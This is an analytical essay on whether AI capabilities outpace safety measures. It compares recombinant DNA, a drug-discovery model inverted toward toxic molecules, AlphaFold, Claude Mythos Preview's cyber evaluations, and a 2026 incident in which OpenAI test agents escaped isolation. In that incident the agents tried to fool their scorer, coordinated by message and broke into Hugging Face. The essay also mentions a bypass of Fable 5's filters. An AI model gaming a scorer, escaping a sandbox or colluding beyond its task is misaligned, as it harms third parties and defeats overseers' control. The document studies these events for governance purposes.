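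The hazard turned out to be low. In the late 1970s, for example, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

The caution also made some research harder. In 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to go to a high-security British government laboratory at Porton Down to try to clone the human insulin gene. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the sample. A rival team, which had avoided most of the restrictions by building the gene chemically, succeeded first. Watson came to regret signing the letter.

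Most of this burden came from the guidelines rather than the pause, which lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The fact that nothing went wrong also doesn't make the pause a mistake, because nobody knew in 1974 how low the risk was. Some of the evidence for that came from experiments that researchers did later under strict containment.

Scientists noticed a possible hazard in recombinant DNA research and paused before any harm occurred, which counts against the claim that safety measures can't be ready in time. But we can't tell from this case whether the pause prevented anything. DeepMind published AlphaFold without needing anyone's permission, and that led to no known disaster either, probably because the hazard was low in both cases.

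### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina and Ekins worked for a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. Its model proposed new molecules and normally avoided ones that seemed likely to be toxic. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to discuss how its technology might be misused, so the researchers ran an experiment in which they made the model favor toxic molecules instead.

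The model then generated many molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, so the predictions about the new ones are untested. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the molecule, which is difficult and dangerous.

This case shows that not all scientific AI is benign. Well-meaning researchers built both AlphaFold and the drug-discovery model as narrow tools for medicine and biology, but only the drug-discovery model suggests molecules to make. Anyone who had assumed it would be safe because AlphaFold was safe would have been wrong.

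But the study is a poor example of a sudden jump. Chemists had been developing such models for years, and the technology did not change on the day of the experiment. The researchers had spent much of their careers in the field, but they were surprised because they had never seriously considered the possibility. A hazard can build up gradually and still catch people unprepared if nobody has looked for it.

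One important safety measure, the Chemical Weapons Convention, had also been in force since 1997. It bans making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody had thought of when governments negotiated it. The treaty doesn't cover the software and can't stop someone who ignores the law, but because of it governments didn't have to start from nothing. Whether safety measures lag behind an advance therefore depends partly on how broadly earlier ones were written.

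### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general AI system that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, examined it before its release.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts. It couldn't finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial systems.

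AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

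The test was also too easy to show how far above the trend they were. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even under a limit on how much text it could process.

Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos Preview could handle tasks four times as long as the February trend predicted. That is two doublings, so the model would have arrived about nine months early, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts uses to pick out rare jumps. To be ten years ahead of this trend, a model would have to handle tasks nearly 50 million times as long as predicted. Measuring jumps in years works badly for something that improves this fast, and nine months could matter a great deal to defenders who had planned to be ready in a year.

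Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, disputes that there was a jump. He says Mythos Preview was not far off trend on a broad index of AI capability. *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also rejects the idea of a one-off event, but makes the more worrying argument that cyber capability is rising faster with every release. It bases this on Mythos Preview together with GPT-5.5, for which AISI published results only about two weeks later.

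Marcus and AISI could both be right. A broad index averages many skills, so a sharp gain in one may hardly affect the average. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's cyber skills to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If so, an ordinary gain in general ability could have been enough to make whole attacks feasible.

The simulated network attack suggests how this could work. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. That is a clear but unspectacular improvement, yet Mythos Preview sometimes reached the end, which no earlier model had done. If each of 32 steps had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of completing them all would be *p*<sup>32</sup>:

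| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Real attacks aren't this simple, because some steps are much harder than others and a model can try again. But the table shows how a small improvement at each step can make complete attacks likely when they were once rare. Christiano would see gradual progress in the first column, while Yudkowsky could cite the second as an example of a sudden jump.

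For safety, the second column probably matters more, since an attacker needs the whole attack to work. But AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

### How Anthropic limited access

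Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The project launched with 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, which these organisations could try to fix before attackers had a similar tool. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries by early June.

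Anthropic also used filters, as well as partner selection, to limit what people could do with its models. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. The general public could use Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but adds automated filters that block many requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted later Mythos versions to vetted organisations too, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

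The US government then acted quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June, three days after the release, the government applied export controls to both models because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models but couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

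Officials had shown no such urgency about AlphaFold. They could also act on Fable 5 after its release, because it ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Their response was fast but poorly targeted, because an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

A head start of this kind probably lasts for months. AISI evaluated a downloadable model and found that it trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If the shorter gap also held for Mythos Preview, a downloadable model with similar abilities would appear between August and November 2026. That gap is about as long as DeepMind could have kept AlphaFold's practical capability to itself.

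Anthropic at least had a plan for using the time. Organisations can fix software flaws in weeks, whereas the laws and screening systems that would reduce biological risks take years. So Mythos Preview is partly a counterexample to the lag argument. Anthropic recognised a serious hazard and had a suitable measure in place on the first day, though it had chosen that measure itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

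Limiting customers' access can't prevent harm that occurs before there are any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the models as agents in an isolated environment and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

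The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

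Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents weren't trying to damage Hugging Face. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the very long transcripts, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had no chance to check the company's account, which is the source of most details about damage and warnings.

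According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained passwords and similar credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

The company had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to get around a block on internet access and failed |
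| 26 May | Other agents succeeded, and around this time an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; staff investigated and decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed after some fixes |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
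| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible |

More than six weeks passed between the first successful escape to the internet and the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

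OpenAI also seems to have had a useful safeguard that it wasn't using where the danger was greatest. When it later applied the automatic review system from its products to a sample of what the agents had done, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran this test in hindsight and has an interest in showing that its products are safe, so the system might have missed more in live use.

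It is therefore hard to blame the attack on a sudden jump in the agents' abilities. The agents became noticeably more successful between May and July, and OpenAI was surprised by how well they worked together. But no published forecast shows that these abilities came even months ahead of schedule. Faster reactions might have prevented the attack even if AI had progressed just as quickly.

More importantly, the harm came before release, so a review held only at release would have been too late. For a model that OpenAI never meant to release, that review might not have happened at all. It made sense to measure governance lag for AlphaFold from July 2021, when outsiders could first run the system, but for agents that can act by themselves, it has to be measured from when the developer first runs them with tools.

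The attack also bears on the technical version of the lag argument, which AlphaFold couldn't test. The agents skilfully pursued ends that their makers hadn't intended, which resembles Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations when its good behaviour doesn't. But OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and breaking through barriers. The agents may therefore partly have carried over bad behaviour learned in training, whereas Soares's claim is about good behaviour that breaks down.

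### The pauses that followed

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. On 7 August it announced a slower release of Astra, its next major model, because of what Astra might be able to do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the attack, and that the announcement may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

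Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training of the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also begun monitoring its most capable models more closely during training and testing, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, which may be why OpenAI hadn't done it everywhere before.

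OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Meta said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

These pauses resemble the one in 1974 because the people doing the work stopped parts of it before any law required them to. But Berg and his colleagues acted on a hypothetical hazard, while OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their agents had broken into other people's systems. They also asked everyone in the field to stop the same experiments, whereas in 2026 each company decided for itself what to pause and for how long.

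Promises did not reliably predict which companies would pause. Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them adequately. It weakened that commitment in February 2026 but still paused some training that summer. A company willing to pause after an incident may not do so on a warning alone, when the case for stopping is less obvious and competitors are still working.

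### Does progress have to be sudden?

Safety measures can be late even when change is steady. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, for example, has risen steadily since scientists began continuous measurements in 1958, but governments didn't agree on a global climate treaty until 1992.

A simple formula separates the causes of delay:

$$\text{governance lag} = \text{preparation time} - \text{warning time}$$

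A safety measure doesn't lag if the warning time, from when people start preparing to when the capability can be used, is longer than the measure takes to prepare. A jump shortens the warning time, but so does ignoring a trend. Suppose a measure takes two years to prepare and a steady trend shows five years ahead that it will be needed. If nobody starts until six months before the capability can be used, the measure will be 18 months late, just as if the capability had appeared with six months' notice.

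People can also misjudge a trend. Suppose a model needs three more doublings on AISI's measure before it becomes dangerous. That would take 24 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but about 14 at the rate it estimated in February 2026. If the later estimate is right, the capability would arrive about ten months early for anyone who had planned around the first one, and it would feel like a jump to them even though progress had been smooth.

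Cyberattacks in late 2026 seem to result more from steady improvement and wider access than from a single advance. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes attackers who let AI agents carry out whole stages of a break-in. At least one operation compared software before and after a security update, worked out the flaw and tried to exploit it, with no person involved. Google's analysts say that attackers still rely on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and systems without the latest updates, but can now exploit them faster and in greater numbers. The number of exploits for previously unknown flaws reached 22 in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

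The response took time here too. On 13 November, the FBI warned about one of the attackers' tools and said that people had been using it against American organisations since at least August. That same month, The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that Switzerland had confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four had succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Neither report gives reason to attribute these attacks to Mythos Preview, and attackers were using several models.

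This evidence supports the worry that AI capabilities can outpace safety measures whenever institutions prepare too slowly, which is a broader worry than the one in the lag argument. If most delays come from ignored warnings, deciding in advance which warning signs should make a developer stop would help more than better forecasts of sudden advances. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June but no rule that would have halted the test.

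### The five cases side by side

None of the cases clearly meets all four conditions of the lag argument. AlphaFold is the best example of a jump, but it caused no known harm. The Hugging Face attack is the best example of harm, though it may have been possible without a jump.

| Case | Did it arrive suddenly? | Were suitable safety measures late? | Could people use it, or could it act, in the meantime? | Was there serious harm that was hard to undo? |
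|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2020–2021 | Yes, probably seven to ten years early | Broader measures came years later, but AlphaFold itself probably needed few | Yes, anyone could download it | None publicly known; the hazard was probably low |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976 | Fairly; a simple method appeared in 1973 | No, scientists paused the riskiest work before official guidelines existed | Yes, but researchers held back | None known; the hazard proved low |
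| Drug-discovery study, 2022 | No, only the realisation was sudden | Partly; the software had no safeguards, but a treaty already banned the weapons | Yes, similar tools were available | None known; the researchers made nothing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Disputed; well above AISI's cyber trend | Partly; Anthropic limited access from the start, but by its own choice | Only selected organisations could use it | None established |
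| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Unclear; there had been signs for two months | Yes, although OpenAI already had a useful safeguard in its products | Yes, the agents acted during testing | Real damage, but apparently limited and mostly repairable |
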